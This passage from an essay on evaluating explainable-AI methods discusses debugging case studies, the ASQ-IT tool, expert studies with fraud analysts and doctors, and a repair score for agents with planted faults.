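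But the case can't show how much the explanation helped, because nobody tried to find the same bug without it. The state the bot received included whether the skill was available, so an engineer reading a plain log of step 11 might have noticed the problem just as quickly. The engineers also work for the company that developed TabularSHAP, and they don't report how often the method didn't help. A single success shows that engineers can use an explanation to find a real fault. To measure the benefit, NetEase could randomly assign new faults to teams with and without the tool for a few months, then compare how many training runs each team needed per repair.

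Debugging usually takes several attempts, and this can affect which tool looks best. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search an agent's behaviour and watch matching clips. People did better on debugging tasks with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. But Rachum and colleagues point out that in one of the studies, people with the fixed summary started with more correct hypotheses, and those with ASQ-IT did better only after participants had repeatedly checked their ideas. A test that stopped at the first answer would have favoured the summary.

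Rachum and colleagues cite a similar finding from AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark in which AI agents investigate language models. Tools that scored well when tested alone often didn't help an agent carry out a whole investigation. Testing a tool alone leaves out the investigator's decisions about when to use it and what to do with its output.

### Why simplified tasks are still worth running

Supporters of simplified tasks can point out that expert studies are often too small to be conclusive. The three fraud analysts were the only ones the retailer had. The experiment with 228 physicians shows that large studies are possible in a large profession, but far fewer people maintain deep RL agents, and those who do may work on very different systems. Despite their results, Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow research down. They want researchers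 to find out why simplified and realistic tasks give different results, and to use that knowledge to design cheap tests that predict real use.

According to the eye-tracking study, giving every doctor the same experience in a real hospital would be nearly impossible, so researchers would need far more participants to detect an effect. A realistic experiment can also be poorly designed. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe one in which five anaesthetists used a model with explanations to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. The researchers compared the doctors' predictions with the model only to their unaided judgment, so the benefit could have come entirely from the model's predictions.

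A study with experts may also reveal little about other applications. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that lists of important features might be poorly suited to fraud review, because analysts mainly see purchases the model is unsure about. The same lists could be more helpful where the model has found a clear pattern that people have missed.

Simplified tasks can still catch a display that people can't read, and such a display wouldn't help experts either. This argument is weaker for tasks in which people predict the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that being able to predict a model's output is either necessary or sufficient for making good decisions with the model. A fraud analyst could use a list of suspicious features to decide what to check without being able to guess the model's score.

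The fraud experiment also didn't show why the explanations didn't help. The analysts may have ignored them, misread them, or understood them and learned nothing new. Amarasinghe and colleagues lean towards the last, since the model may rely on the same signals as the analysts. Asking the analysts a few questions about what each explanation meant would have shown whether misreading was part of the problem.

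Researchers could also make simplified tasks more realistic by giving human engineers the repair test that Rachum and colleagues designed for a language model, and letting them decide how much to use the explanation. One of the planted faults is a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high in a simulated data centre. Rachum and colleagues score the repair as

score = (repaired − broken) / (original − broken)

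where each term is the agent's performance. If the broken agent earns 40 points, the original earned 100 and the repaired one earns 85, the score is 0.75. If engineers without the explanation reach only 70 points, or 0.5, the explanation has added 0.25.

Another condition in their design gives the engineer a plain description of the fault. The repair may still fall short, because fixing a fault can be harder than finding it. With human engineers, the same condition would help separate those who misunderstood the agent from those who understood it but couldn't fix it.
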